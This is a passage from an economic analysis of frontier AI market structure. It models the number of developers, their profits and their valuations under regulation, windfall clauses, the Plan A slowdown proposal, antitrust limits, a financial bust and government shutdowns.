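In the invented market, the fourth firm can absorb up to $5 billion a year in compliance costs, but anything more pushes it out. At $10 billion, three firms remain, and each makes almost exactly what it would have made in the race on quality, but spends the money on compliance instead.

Real compliance costs are probably well below that. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes risk assessments before large training runs, which could eventually become government approval for each run. He expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development does. If it cost 1% of F, or $200 million, four firms would still enter.

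Requiring more safety work could cost developers much more than requiring paperwork and audits. Raising the safety share of compute from 5% to 25%, as in Gan's test, would have cost Anthropic $1.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 11% of its revenue.

The type of cost matters as well as the amount. A duty that adds a cost to every request, such as a check for misuse, raises marginal cost. In the invented market, prices then rise in proportion and each firm still earns S/N², so the number of firms and their profits stay the same. Customers bear the whole cost by getting fewer answers for their money. A duty that costs each firm the same lump sum whatever its sales can drive firms out.

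### A merged or public project

The margin formula fails for a single firm because the firm would raise its price without limit. A government that merged the developers would therefore have to set the price itself.

Regulators usually let the firm charge enough to cover its costs plus a fair return on its owners' investment. One project spends $20 billion to stay at the frontier, which leaves $380 billion of its $400 billion revenue for serving customers. Before any return to owners, the price is therefore 400/380, or 1.05 times marginal cost. That is 21% below the price with four competing firms, mostly because the project pays the fixed cost once instead of four times. If the owners had invested $100 billion and the regulator allowed them 10% a year, the price would be 1.08 times marginal cost and the operating margin 2.5%.

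This comparison assumes that the project keeps its costs down, but a firm has little reason to do so if its regulator reimburses whatever it spends. Still, customers would pay less than they do with four firms unless the project's yearly cost reached $100 billion, five times that of a single competing firm. Quality is the harder problem, because the project might improve more slowly with no rival to overtake it. That may be an advantage for a government that wants a slowdown.

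Belfield proposes something like this for the United States and its allies. A public-private partnership would begin with a pilot project and increase its funding according to the results. It would then absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Its training runs would take place at a few heavily secured sites. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give companies and countries a strong reason to join.

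Belfield argues on economic grounds that only the richest companies and states may soon be able to afford frontier training runs, so the realistic alternatives are giant projects run by big technology companies or by single governments. But the argument assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms would weaken it.

The partnership would also need to decide who sells the model. If several companies could each run it and compete for customers, the project could recover its $20 billion through a 5% royalty on their sales. The companies would become resellers with thin margins, and the value of what they had built as developers would depend on how much the governments paid them to join.

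### Giving away the winnings

A windfall clause, a pledge to give away part of any extreme profits, reduces the prize for winning the race while leaving the market open. Bova and colleagues assume that the pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no firm gives up money while its rivals keep theirs. They find that signing often benefits both firms and society, especially when the race is dangerous.

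Their result depends on how much firms value the causes that receive the money. For example, three equal firms might know one another's capabilities, count a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and compete for a prize of $900 billion. Without a clause, there is a 75% chance of disaster, so each firm expects to win $75 billion. If they pledge two thirds of the prize to causes, and value each donated dollar half as much as a dollar of their own, the chance of disaster falls to 53%. Each firm then expects only $47 billion in cash, but it also benefits from the donation whoever wins, which it values at an expected $141 billion.

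A shareholder who cares only about cash loses $28 billion on this deal. In this example, no size of pledge would raise the expected cash. If firms put no value on the donations, the chance of disaster stays at 75%, because the pledge then shrinks the reward for winning safely without making losing more attractive.

Bova and colleagues assume that a disaster costs a firm only what it could have won. The clause works better if a disaster also destroys other things the firm cares about. In the invented race for AGI, a disaster costs every firm $1.8 trillion. With three firms, cutting the prize from $900 billion to $300 billion lowers the chance of disaster from 31% to 16%, even if the firms think the donations are worthless.

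The clause also reduces the number of firms that enter. In a race that lasts a year, a $900 billion prize attracts eight firms. If the winner keeps only $300 billion, five enter. Each spends $48 billion on the race instead of $98 billion, and the operating margin improves from −224% to −65%. After the race, ordinary sales still support four firms at a 5% margin, since the clause applies only to extreme profits.

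### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal combines several of these forms. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the proposal, the United States and China agree to slow development so that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), chip makers would sell only to licensed customers, and the chips would go to data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but under a ceiling on capability that the two governments raise together. Developers would also publish their research methods and training code, but not the finished models' weights.

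Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo reasons that if nobody races ahead and everyone can read everyone else's research, other developers will catch up without help. By the mid-2030s, several companies in several countries would have reached the ceiling, and AI would have "sort of commoditised".

Whether this means more frontier companies than a race depends on how one thinks the race would end. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, says in Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that the default is one or two companies improving their AI with AI until they take nearly everything. Almost any agreement would leave more firms than that, but it is less clear that one would leave more than the three firms in Sutton's model or the nine developers racing today. For that, published methods would have to cut costs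 by a lot. If they brought F down from $20 billion to $5 billion, the invented market would have eight firms with an operating margin of 2.5%, which resembles the "very slim profit margins" that Dean expects.

Even when the methods are published, each company still has to pay for its own training runs and get a share of the licensed chips, because the weights stay private. If the licensing authorities gave chips mainly to existing companies, Plan A would turn into the three-licence case.

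Dean also thinks that the leading AI companies might grow slightly more slowly than the economy as a whole, even though AI would be driving the economy's growth. In the invented market, if customers' spending doubles to $800 billion, there is room for six firms instead of four. Each firm's sales rise by a third, but its profit before fixed costs falls from $25 billion to $22 billion. An investor who owned the whole industry would do better than one who had picked today's leaders.

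Reserve's chief executive, Nevin Freeman, who hosted the podcast, doubted that leaders would lose their position so easily, because the companies furthest ahead have the most money and would be the first to use the new technology on their own work. Dean agreed that this snowball effect happens by default and that some of it might persist, but he expected the necessary equipment and talent to change too fast for old advantages to last.

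Plan A would send much of the money from scarce computing power to the public. Governments would limit compute and let companies trade permits for it, and the proceeds would fund a dividend to citizens, much as auctioned licences would raise money for the treasury. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

The three published proposals would therefore leave very different industries. The valuations for the second and third are inferences from the invented market.

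| Proposal | Frontier developers | Profits | Valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Many, in several countries | Slim margins | Leaders may lag the wider market |
| Allied public-private partnership | One, once it has absorbed the others | The return that governments allow | Set by the terms on which companies join |
| Windfall clause | Fewer during the race, four afterwards | Ordinary profits stay, extreme ones shrink | Lower, because the prize is smaller |

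### What competition law allows

Companies can't bring about most of these outcomes by private agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts apply one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

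If two developers promised not to undercut each other's prices so that both could afford safety research, a court could still rule the promise illegal without considering the research. Joint safety testing, such as the evaluations OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's public models in 2025, is much easier to defend.

An agreement on pace is the difficult case, because slowing down can look like restricting output. If the four firms in the invented market agreed to answer a quarter fewer requests and described this as caution, the price would rise by a third, customers would still spend $400 billion, and the firms would save $75 billion a year in serving costs. An agreement to train more slowly doesn't raise prices so directly, but Felstead thinks it also risks per se treatment if developers commit by contract to hold back research and products.

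Felstead works through four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 for models that fail tests of dangerous capabilities.

| Version | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer pauses by its own choice | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause if any model fails | High, and the per se rule may apply |
| Each hires the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one model fails | Uncertain, with some argument for the rule of reason |
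| The law requires the pause | None |

The argument for the rule of reason in the third version comes from college sport, where the Supreme Court has accepted that teams must agree on some rules or there would be no games to sell. An independent auditor with objective tests might help developers argue that their agreement is necessary in the same way. Felstead doesn't claim that the argument would succeed.

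A developer that joins forces with a rival takes on more legal risk than one that only pauses. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the other project's consent to assist, and a court might see that arrangement as an agreement to limit output. A full merger would also fall under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which prohibits anticompetitive mergers.

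The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reassure developers by issuing guidance, which Anthropic has asked for. Some legal risk would remain, because state attorneys general and private companies can also sue. A law requiring the pause would remove that risk, which gives developers who want a slowdown a practical reason to ask for legislation. The White House accord can't remove it because it is voluntary.

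### Protecting the incumbents

A common objection is that safety rules protect the companies that already lead. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, raises it against the American pre-release review. The companies that have read the secret framework are the big ones, while open-source developers largely missed the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework.

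The invented market supports the objection more than one might expect. Suppose a rule costs every firm $6 billion a year. The fourth firm leaves, and each remaining firm's profit rises from $5 billion to $18.4 billion, so it recovers its share of the rule's cost three times over. A leading company could therefore sincerely support a rule for safety reasons and also profit greatly from it, and outsiders would have trouble telling which motive mattered more.

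But if compliance costs less than $5 billion, as Belfield estimates, the same rule costs incumbents money without driving anyone out. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers. Belfield would apply the duties only to training runs above a rising threshold of computing power, so that only a few companies would ever face them. In Sutton's model, the unregulated race leaves the same three firms as the licences do, because the cost of keeping up shuts out the fourth.

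The objection is even weaker for copycat products that trail the frontier, since none of these rules would stop a company from selling them. It is strongest against a fixed number of licences and against secret rules. Publishing the framework would answer the objection to secret rules with almost no downside, unless the details would help someone evade the tests.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests a trade to address the first. Leading developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour (protection from lawsuits) so they can cooperate against security threats such as Chinese theft of their models. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Any company with servers could then offer those models, and competition among the hosts would push the price towards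 the cost of computing.

Suppose that in the invented market, hosts sell at cost an open model that has 80% of the quality of the three licence holders' models and costs as much to run. The licence holders can then charge at most 1.25 times marginal cost before customers switch, so each one's yearly profit drops from $24.4 billion to $6.7 billion. That is close to the result with a fourth competitor.

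The released model needs between about 67% and 85% of the leaders' quality. Below that range it doesn't affect their price, and above it the three leaders can no longer cover the $20 billion, so one of them would have to leave. The Manhattan Institute also expects the workable range to be narrow, but its reasons are that the models have to beat Chinese ones, be safe enough to publish and avoid giving away the developers' secrets.

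### Too few firms or too many

Governments also have a stake in how many providers there are. Gertz and Kilcrease, who study economic security at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, warn that a government loses much of its power over a provider that becomes too big to fail. They also warn that having many providers makes it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety.

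The Fable 5 shutdown illustrates the first danger. The government could order the shutdown partly because Anthropic's customers could turn to OpenAI and Google. If hospitals, banks and the army all depended on a single merged project, an official who found a fault in its model would have to choose between leaving the model running and stopping their work. Public ownership would make it easier for the government to direct the project, but shutting down the model would still stop that work.

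Gertz and Kilcrease want the government to say what level of concentration it considers acceptable and when AI companies may coordinate on safety. The agencies' existing HHI threshold of 1,800 would be a demanding standard, since four equal firms have an HHI of 2,500 and three have 3,333. Equal firms fall below the threshold only if there are at least six of them, which in the invented market requires a fixed cost of about $11 billion or less.

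Many developers would be easier to supervise if they all depended on the same few suppliers. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Plan A relies on this concentration. It estimates that inspectors could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, so governments could let in many developers and still see what almost all of them were doing.

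That control would weaken as chips became easier to make. Dean expects the advantages of today's chip companies to shrink within a few years under the plan, once many developers have AI that can design hardware and robots that can build it. Astral Codex Ten adds that if a university's computers could one day train a dangerous model, inspectors could not find every machine capable of doing so. A government that had allowed dozens of developers into the market would then lose its best means of supervising them.

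## Working out who survives a collapse

The number of developers can also fall without any agreement or rule limiting it. A financial bust begins when revenue falls short of the plan lenders relied on. Lenders withdraw or demand more interest, and developers can't pay for the computing power they ordered years ahead. Data centres and whole companies go on sale cheaply, and rivals with income from other businesses buy them.

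### What the industry has promised to spend

Five American companies do most of the building. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle made $381 billion of capital investments in 2025, and their forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Some of this investment is unrelated to AI, since the same companies already invested $155 billion in 2022. The 2026 forecast equals about 2.4% of American GDP, while telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s.

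Their future commitments are even larger. In October 2026 Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion. ITHome's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛* breaks this down into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share exceeds $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it to data centre leases that haven't started yet and run for up to 30 years. The count is a rough guide to AI spending, because it includes content licences and Meta's consumer gadgets but leaves out existing leases and debt.

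Estimates of the revenue needed to justify the investment differ widely. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, cites J.P. Morgan's figure of $650 billion a year and Bain's of $2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. That is a sixth of the lower figure, though other companies also earn money from AI.

Anthropic's commitments are the easiest to examine. They total $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). About $70 billion falls due within a year, and the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

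This could become a problem even if revenue doesn't fall. Suppose Anthropic's sales stayed at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, the $70 billion covered all its computing, and its other running costs stayed at about $23 billion. It would be $25 billion short in the first year and have $107 billion left. If the payments then doubled to $140 billion, an invented figure, it would be $95 billion short in the second year and have $12 billion left. The share sale in November gave it more time, but Nolan had already reported slowing growth.

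### Who owes what to whom

Many of the suppliers waiting for these payments also invest in the developers, lend to them or compete with them. The Anthropic amounts below come from Hindustan Times and the OpenAI amounts from Matsuoka.

| Who pays | Who receives | Amount | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broadcom | about $161 billion | Broadcom guarantees loans for the chips |
| Anthropic | Google | about $121 billion | Google owns a stake and sells rival models |
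| Anthropic | SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | SpaceX owns the developer of Grok |
| Anthropic | Amazon | about $110 billion | Amazon owns a stake and lends to Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Oracle | about $300 billion | Oracle borrows to build the data centres |
| OpenAI | AMD | $90 billion | The deal includes rights to buy shares |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion | Amazon is an investor |

Some of these promises are more legally binding than others. Anthropic can drop the SpaceX deal early, and the terms of OpenAI's contract with Oracle are not public. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was only a letter of intent, and it stalled in February 2026.

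Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company records $10 billion in revenue but has only received its own money back. It also records a gain on its stake if the developer's valuation rises. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. In a bust, the cloud company would lose a customer and write down its stake at the same time. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies past manias, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that "nobody fully understands" such structures until they fail (*When it all comes crashing down*, 2025).

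In its $63 billion deal of October 2026, Broadcom takes on part of the lenders' risk. A specially created company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and the lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, 2026). Suppose $60 billion is outstanding and the chips sell for $20 billion. Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion and the lenders would lose $16.5 billion. The chips may well sell badly, because they are Google's TPUs, which fewer customers can use than can use Nvidia's chips.

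According to wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*, some banks considered pulling out before the deal closed, and Broadcom's chief executive kept them in by promising higher interest and wider guarantees. This was a mild version of lenders withdrawing. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, reportedly pays 16% interest on long-term debt, a figure Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* takes from the economist Dean Baker.

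Other terms would make a revenue miss more expensive. Anthropic may cover lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom at 9% interest. If it misses the revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would add $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price, which would further dilute the other shareholders.

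### How fast demand has to grow

Matsuoka's scenario model estimates the growth in demand that would fill the planned data centres. It measures capacity by how much data the chips can read from memory per second, because an AI model has to read its active parameters from memory for every token it writes. Matsuoka assumes that capacity will grow by 45% in 2027, 40% in 2028 and 30% in 2029, or 2.6-fold in all. Another assumption is that the data read per token will fall by 30% a year, as developers compress their models and send easy requests to smaller ones.

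If customers use twice as many tokens each year and memory traffic per token falls 30% a year, total traffic grows 1.4-fold a year. After three years it is 2.7 times as large and just fills the new capacity. If token use grows only 1.5-fold a year, traffic rises 5% a year, and by 2029 more than half the capacity is idle. Matsuoka estimates that token use must roughly double every year for four years to fill the capacity. The required growth drops to 1.6-fold a year if efficiency improves by only 15% a year and rises to 2.4-fold if it improves by 45%, so greater efficiency makes a glut more likely.

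Token use was growing four- to sevenfold a year in mid-2026, but Matsuoka discounts this growth rate to two- or threefold. Some of the growth comes from AI summaries that Google adds to search results, some from sales below cost, and much from agents rereading the same text. Companies had also begun to ration their employees' use.

Price is the other condition. Matsuoka calculates what share of tokens would have to sell at premium prices for each year's chips to break even, and thinks 10–20% is realistic.

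| Year of purchase | If top prices hold | If top prices fall with cheap ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 31% | not the worst year |
| 2027 | 8–11% | 8–11% |
| 2028–2029 | 10–17% | 21–38% if memory stays scarce |

A company whose older chips have already paid for themselves can survive on much lower prices than one buying new chips. It needs about $0.054 per petabyte of data moved to cover its running costs, while a company buying new chips in 2026 needs about $0.174. In Matsuoka's crash scenario, small cloud companies break the terms of their loans first. Companies then cancel data centres planned for 2028 and 2029, memory prices collapse, and frontier developers merge. The developer that owns the most infrastructure has to restructure its debts first.

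Matsuoka therefore thought Anthropic was well placed because it rented old chips. Anthropic's filing a few months later weakens this argument. The company has committed about $161 billion to Broadcom equipment leases, and in a bust, a lease that a company can't cancel is as heavy a burden as a purchase. However, deliveries under the October deal start in 2027, the safest year in the table.

The price warning is harder to interpret. Matsuoka treats a cut of more than 30% in the leading models' prices as a warning that top prices are falling along with cheap ones. Anthropic charged about $25–30 per million output tokens for its Opus models in May 2026 and charges $20 for Opus 5.5, a cut of 20–33%. But Anthropic says it kept its margins, so the cut may reflect lower serving costs rather than pressure from cheap models.

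The model also compares demand with a fixed building plan, although companies would cancel some projects as demand slowed. These cancellations would reduce the industry's glut but leave suppliers with fewer orders.

### The invented market after a bust

Suppose customers' yearly spending in the invented market falls from $400 billion to $160 billion, while each firm's fixed cost stays at $20 billion.

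| Firms | Revenue per firm | Profit before fixed cost | Profit after fixed cost | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $40 billion | $10 billion | −$10 billion | −25% |
| 3 | $53.3 billion | $17.8 billion | −$2.2 billion | −4% |
| 2 | $80 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | 25% |

After the bust, each of the four firms loses $10 billion a year, and if one left, the remaining three would still lose money. When only two remain, each earns four times what it earned before the bust, and the price rises from 1.33 to 2 times marginal cost. Industry profit doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion, although customers spend 60% less.

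A smaller fall also forces firms out. The fourth firm starts to lose money once revenue drops by more than 20%, and the third once it drops by more than 55%.

After the first exit, the remaining three firms each lose $2.2 billion a year, but once one more leaves, the other two will each earn $20 billion a year. One year of that profit would cover nine years of losses, so every firm wants to wait for another to leave. The next to leave is probably the one that runs out of money, even though it may have the best model. The AI Now Institute argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can afford short-term losses because they have plenty of money and gain from the demand for cloud services.

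Long contracts make the losses much larger. Before the bust, each firm spends $75 billion a year serving customers, and afterwards it needs to spend only $30 billion. If its contracts still require the full $75 billion, it loses $55 billion a year instead of $10 billion. Running the spare chips wouldn't help, because customers spend $160 billion however many answers they get. The firm wouldn't gain by closing voluntarily either, since it would still owe the money, so firms may not exit until lenders refuse to keep lending or a court cancels the contracts.

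### When a bust makes room for others

A bust that makes computing cheap also lowers the cost of staying at the frontier. If the fixed cost fell by the same 60% as revenue, to $8 billion, all four firms could stay and keep their 5% operating margin. If it fell to $5 billion, the market could support five firms.

The effect on entry depends on who gets the cheap chips. If the survivors buy them all, a newcomer's costs don't fall. Ramzanali proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, which would give outsiders cheap computing too.

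Sutton's model of quality competition also predicts more survivors, as long as firms can cut their research budgets. With γ at 4 and revenue of $160 billion, three firms each spend $11.9 billion on research instead of $29.6 billion and keep their 11% operating margin. If contracts hold spending at the old level, three firms lose money and only two can survive. A third could return once the contracts expire, so the high margins after a bust might last only until then.

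Open-weight models let others enter, but mostly as sellers of existing models. Suppose hosting companies sell an open model at cost, with 80% of the quality of the two survivors' models. The survivors can then charge at most 1.25 times marginal cost. Each earns $16 billion before its fixed cost and loses $4 billion after it, so one of them has to leave. The remaining frontier developer has an operating margin of 7.5% instead of 25%, and competes with dozens of small hosts. The market can support two frontier developers only if the open model has no more than 75% of their quality.

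Customers have already moved some way in this direction. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models handle more than a third of companies' tokens, up from 23% a year earlier. That is well above Menlo's 19%, but the two surveys cover different companies. After a bust, there might be less money to train new open models, and existing ones would slowly fall behind.

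### What happened to railways and telecoms

*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a railway-style bust could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railway bust began much as the chain above does. The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a railway but had found only $14 million by early 1873, partly because war in Europe had made investors there more cautious, according to Fortune (2026). Alhambra Partners, an investment adviser, estimates that about a quarter of American railways went bankrupt after the panic of 1873, and about a quarter again after the panic of 1893.

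By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. This supports Wheeler on the direction of change, but the consolidation took about thirty years and a second wave of bankruptcies. Construction recovered after the first bust.

J.P. Morgan's banking syndicate reorganised bankrupt railways, which suggests that access to money mattered more than size in determining who bought them. In AI, the most likely buyers are therefore cloud companies, chip makers and investors, including some that have never trained a frontier model.

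National concentration stayed low by today's standards. If the seven groups were equal, each had 9.5% of the track and the HHI was at most about 950, far below the 1,800 at which American agencies now consider a market highly concentrated. But a farmer with only one railway nearby still faced a monopoly. AI customers can buy from any developer online, so national or global concentration is a better measure of the choice they have.

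The internet bust was faster. An estimated 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies launched around the turn of the century, and 4,800 of them, roughly half to two thirds, were gone by mid-2003. In telecoms, according to Brookings, a 1996 law encouraged phone and cable companies to enter each other's markets, and consolidation followed. Some of that consolidation closely fits Wheeler's warning. For example, Verizon bought MCI, the company that emerged from WorldCom's bankruptcy.

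Neither precedent settles how an AI bust would end, because the assets differ. Track and fibre-optic cable stay useful for decades, so later companies could build on them cheaply. But Matsuoka writes off AI chips over four years, so a newcomer would have to buy them soon after the bust, when raising money is hardest.

Data centre spending is also expected to take a larger share of GDP than railways did on average. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* compares American railway construction, which took 2.24% of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890, with the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of 3.63% for data centres from 2025 to 2032. Railway spending did reach nearly 5% in the peak years of the early 1870s. A bigger bust could also hurt the buyers. Alphabet and Meta both have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in, and Google would lose Anthropic's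 payments just as it was deciding whether to buy the company. Ramzanali separates a bust confined to AI from an economy-wide crash in which banks cut lending to everyone. In an economy-wide crash, a healthy company might not be able to raise the money to buy a failing one, even at a low price.

Chinese developers may be less exposed to a collapse. Matsuoka argues that Beijing funds its build-out as industrial policy and would keep spending through a downturn, as it did when Huawei expanded in telecoms. But Chinese companies also depend on investors, and Common Dreams reports that an index of Chinese technology shares lost 40% in under four months in 2026.

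### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A small case from 2026 shows how little a failed AI company can have left to sell. Character.AI, which runs a service where people talk to invented characters, was once valued at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, and in early December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is at most about 3% of the earlier valuation.

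Much of the company's value may have left before the auction. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) lists Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI alongside Microsoft's hiring-and-licensing deal with Inflection AI. Mint expects a loss of confidence in AI to lead to a fire sale of start-ups, with large technology companies picking up talent and technology. The auction buyer got the service, which will keep running, and its adult users' data.

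Character.AI sells a companion service and doesn't compete to train the most capable general-purpose models, so it isn't a frontier developer and its failure leaves the count of nine unchanged. Its failure is also weak evidence about a general bust, because the company faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users while the rest of the industry was growing. A frontier developer's researchers, chips and unreleased models would probably sell for far more than Character.AI's assets, provided the researchers stayed until the sale.

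### Shutdown by disaster or law

Lawsuits like these can ruin a company whose product is still popular. Wealth only partly protects a developer from them. Suppose a court awards $200 billion in damages after an accident. A developer worth $50 billion goes bankrupt, and its owners lose $50 billion. One worth $500 billion survives, but its owners lose $200 billion. The richer company is more likely to survive but is also a better target for a claim. Neither could pay if the damage ran to trillions.

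Rivals that had no part in the accident might gain customers, or they might lose insurers, lenders and public trust, as the firm that caused it would. The race models assume the worst case, in which a disaster ends every developer's profits, no matter who caused it.

Financial strength may not protect a developer from a government order. Export controls took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026, during the quarter when the company made its first operating profit. Officials lifted the restrictions through informal negotiations, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) describe in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Under such a system, good relations with the government may protect a developer better than large cash reserves.

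The effect on the market depends on whom the order covers. If the government permanently closed one of the four firms in the original $400 billion market, each of the others would gain $19.4 billion a year. They would gain the same amount under the three-licence rule, so they would have the same reason to lobby for the closure.

If the order closed all four for six months, cash would matter again. Each firm would lose $50 billion in revenue and still pay $10 billion in fixed costs. Contracts for computing power would cost each firm another $37.5 billion, unless they excused payment after a government order. A firm without $47.5 billion, or a backer willing to lend it, might never reopen. In a permanent shutdown, Google could survive as a company because it has other businesses, but it would no longer be a frontier developer.

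An American order wouldn't close the four Chinese developers on the list of nine, and nobody could recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Customers abroad would probably switch to those developers and models. The best-financed developers might then be gone while weaker ones kept selling, unless governments banned those too. In Matsuoka's geopolitical scenario, which he gives a 12% probability, Western governments restrict Chinese open models while their own developers keep operating. The Western companies would face less competition and could raise their prices.

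## Valuing a developer across the scenarios

A developer's value to an investor in each scenario depends on its annual profit, how long the profits are likely to last and how fast they grow.

### The formula

Suppose a company earns a profit P this year and pays all of it to its owners. Its profit grows at a rate g, and so does its value, V. Each year there is also a probability h, the hazard, of a disaster that leaves the company worthless. Over the year the owners expect to receive P, gain gV from growth and lose hV to the hazard. Investors who require a return of r will pay the price at which these add up to rV:

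P + gV − hV = rV

Rearranging gives

V = P/(r + h − g)

In the invented market, let r be 10% and g be 3%. A firm that survives the race on quality earns $14.8 billion a year. With no hazard it would be worth 14.8/0.07 = $211 billion. A hazard of 5% a year reduces that to 14.8/0.12 = $123 billion. An investor who demanded a 15% return from a firm with no hazard would also pay $123 billion, so each point of hazard has the same effect as a point of required return.

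The formula assumes a constant hazard, which fits poorly if the danger is concentrated in a short period. Gan's baseline race has a 75% chance of catastrophe within 18 months, equivalent to a hazard of 92% a year. If that hazard lasted forever, the same firm would be worth about $15 billion, or one year's profit. If the danger ended after 18 months, the firm would be worth about $59 billion.

### One of four firms

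Suppose the invented market starts with four equal firms and settles into one of four outcomes. The profits come from the entry models, and the hazards and weights are invented.

| Outcome | Firms left | Yearly profit ($ billion) | Hazard | Value of a survivor ($ billion) | Chance of surviving | Value to each of the four now ($ billion) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3 | 14.8 | 5% | 123 | 75% | 93 | 40% |
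| Cooperation, open entry | 4 | 5 | 1% | 63 | 100% | 63 | 20% |
| Cooperation, three licences | 3 | 24.4 | 1% | 306 | 75% | 229 | 10% |
| Collapse | 2 | 20 | 1% | 250 | 50% | 125 | 30% |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives about $110 billion. Each weight is the probability that the industry ends up in that scenario, since it may pass through more than one on the way.

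A firm can also move between scenarios while an investor holds its shares. If it has a probability x each year of moving to a scenario where it is worth W, its value becomes (P + xW)/(r + h + x − g). A race survivor with a 10% yearly chance of getting one of three licences is worth (14.8 + 30.6)/0.22 = $206 billion, compared with $123 billion without that chance.

### What changes the ranking

The biggest difference in the table is between the two kinds of cooperation. They have the same hazard, but a licence holder is worth nearly five times as much as a firm in the open market. Swapping the weights on open entry and licences would raise the average from $110 billion to $127 billion. An investor who expects cooperation therefore needs to know whether the rules will limit entry.

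The race is worth more to shareholders than open cooperation if its hazard is below about 11% a year, and worth more than a collapse only if the hazard is below about 2%. These comparisons count only the value to the firms' owners.

Safety can raise valuations if it doesn't bring in more competitors. With a spending cap and $10 billion of compliance costs, three firms each earn $14.4 billion, almost the same as in the race. At a hazard of 1%, a survivor is worth $181 billion instead of $123 billion.

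The collapse figure assumes that the two survivors keep their high profits. If new firms entered after five years and pushed each firm's profit back to its old level, a survivor would be worth about $124 billion instead of $250 billion. Each of the original four firms would then have a stake worth $62 billion, about the same as under open cooperation.

In practice, survival odds also differ between firms. A firm with rich backers and a 90% chance of surviving a collapse would be worth $225 billion in that scenario, while one with a 10% chance would be worth only $25 billion.

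The $110 billion weighted average also leaves out losses during the transition. Each of the four firms in the collapsed market loses $10 billion a year, so waiting two years for rivals to leave would cost each one $20 billion. If contracts stopped them from cutting their serving costs, each would lose $110 billion over the two years. That would use up most of the $125 billion and lower the weighted average to $77 billion. Owners who refused to cover the losses would lose their firm.

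The race figure also leaves out the contest for a prize. If four firms competed for the invented $900 billion prize, each would expect a net gain of $56 billion. Including that gain would raise the weighted average by more than $20 billion.

### Reading expectations from investment

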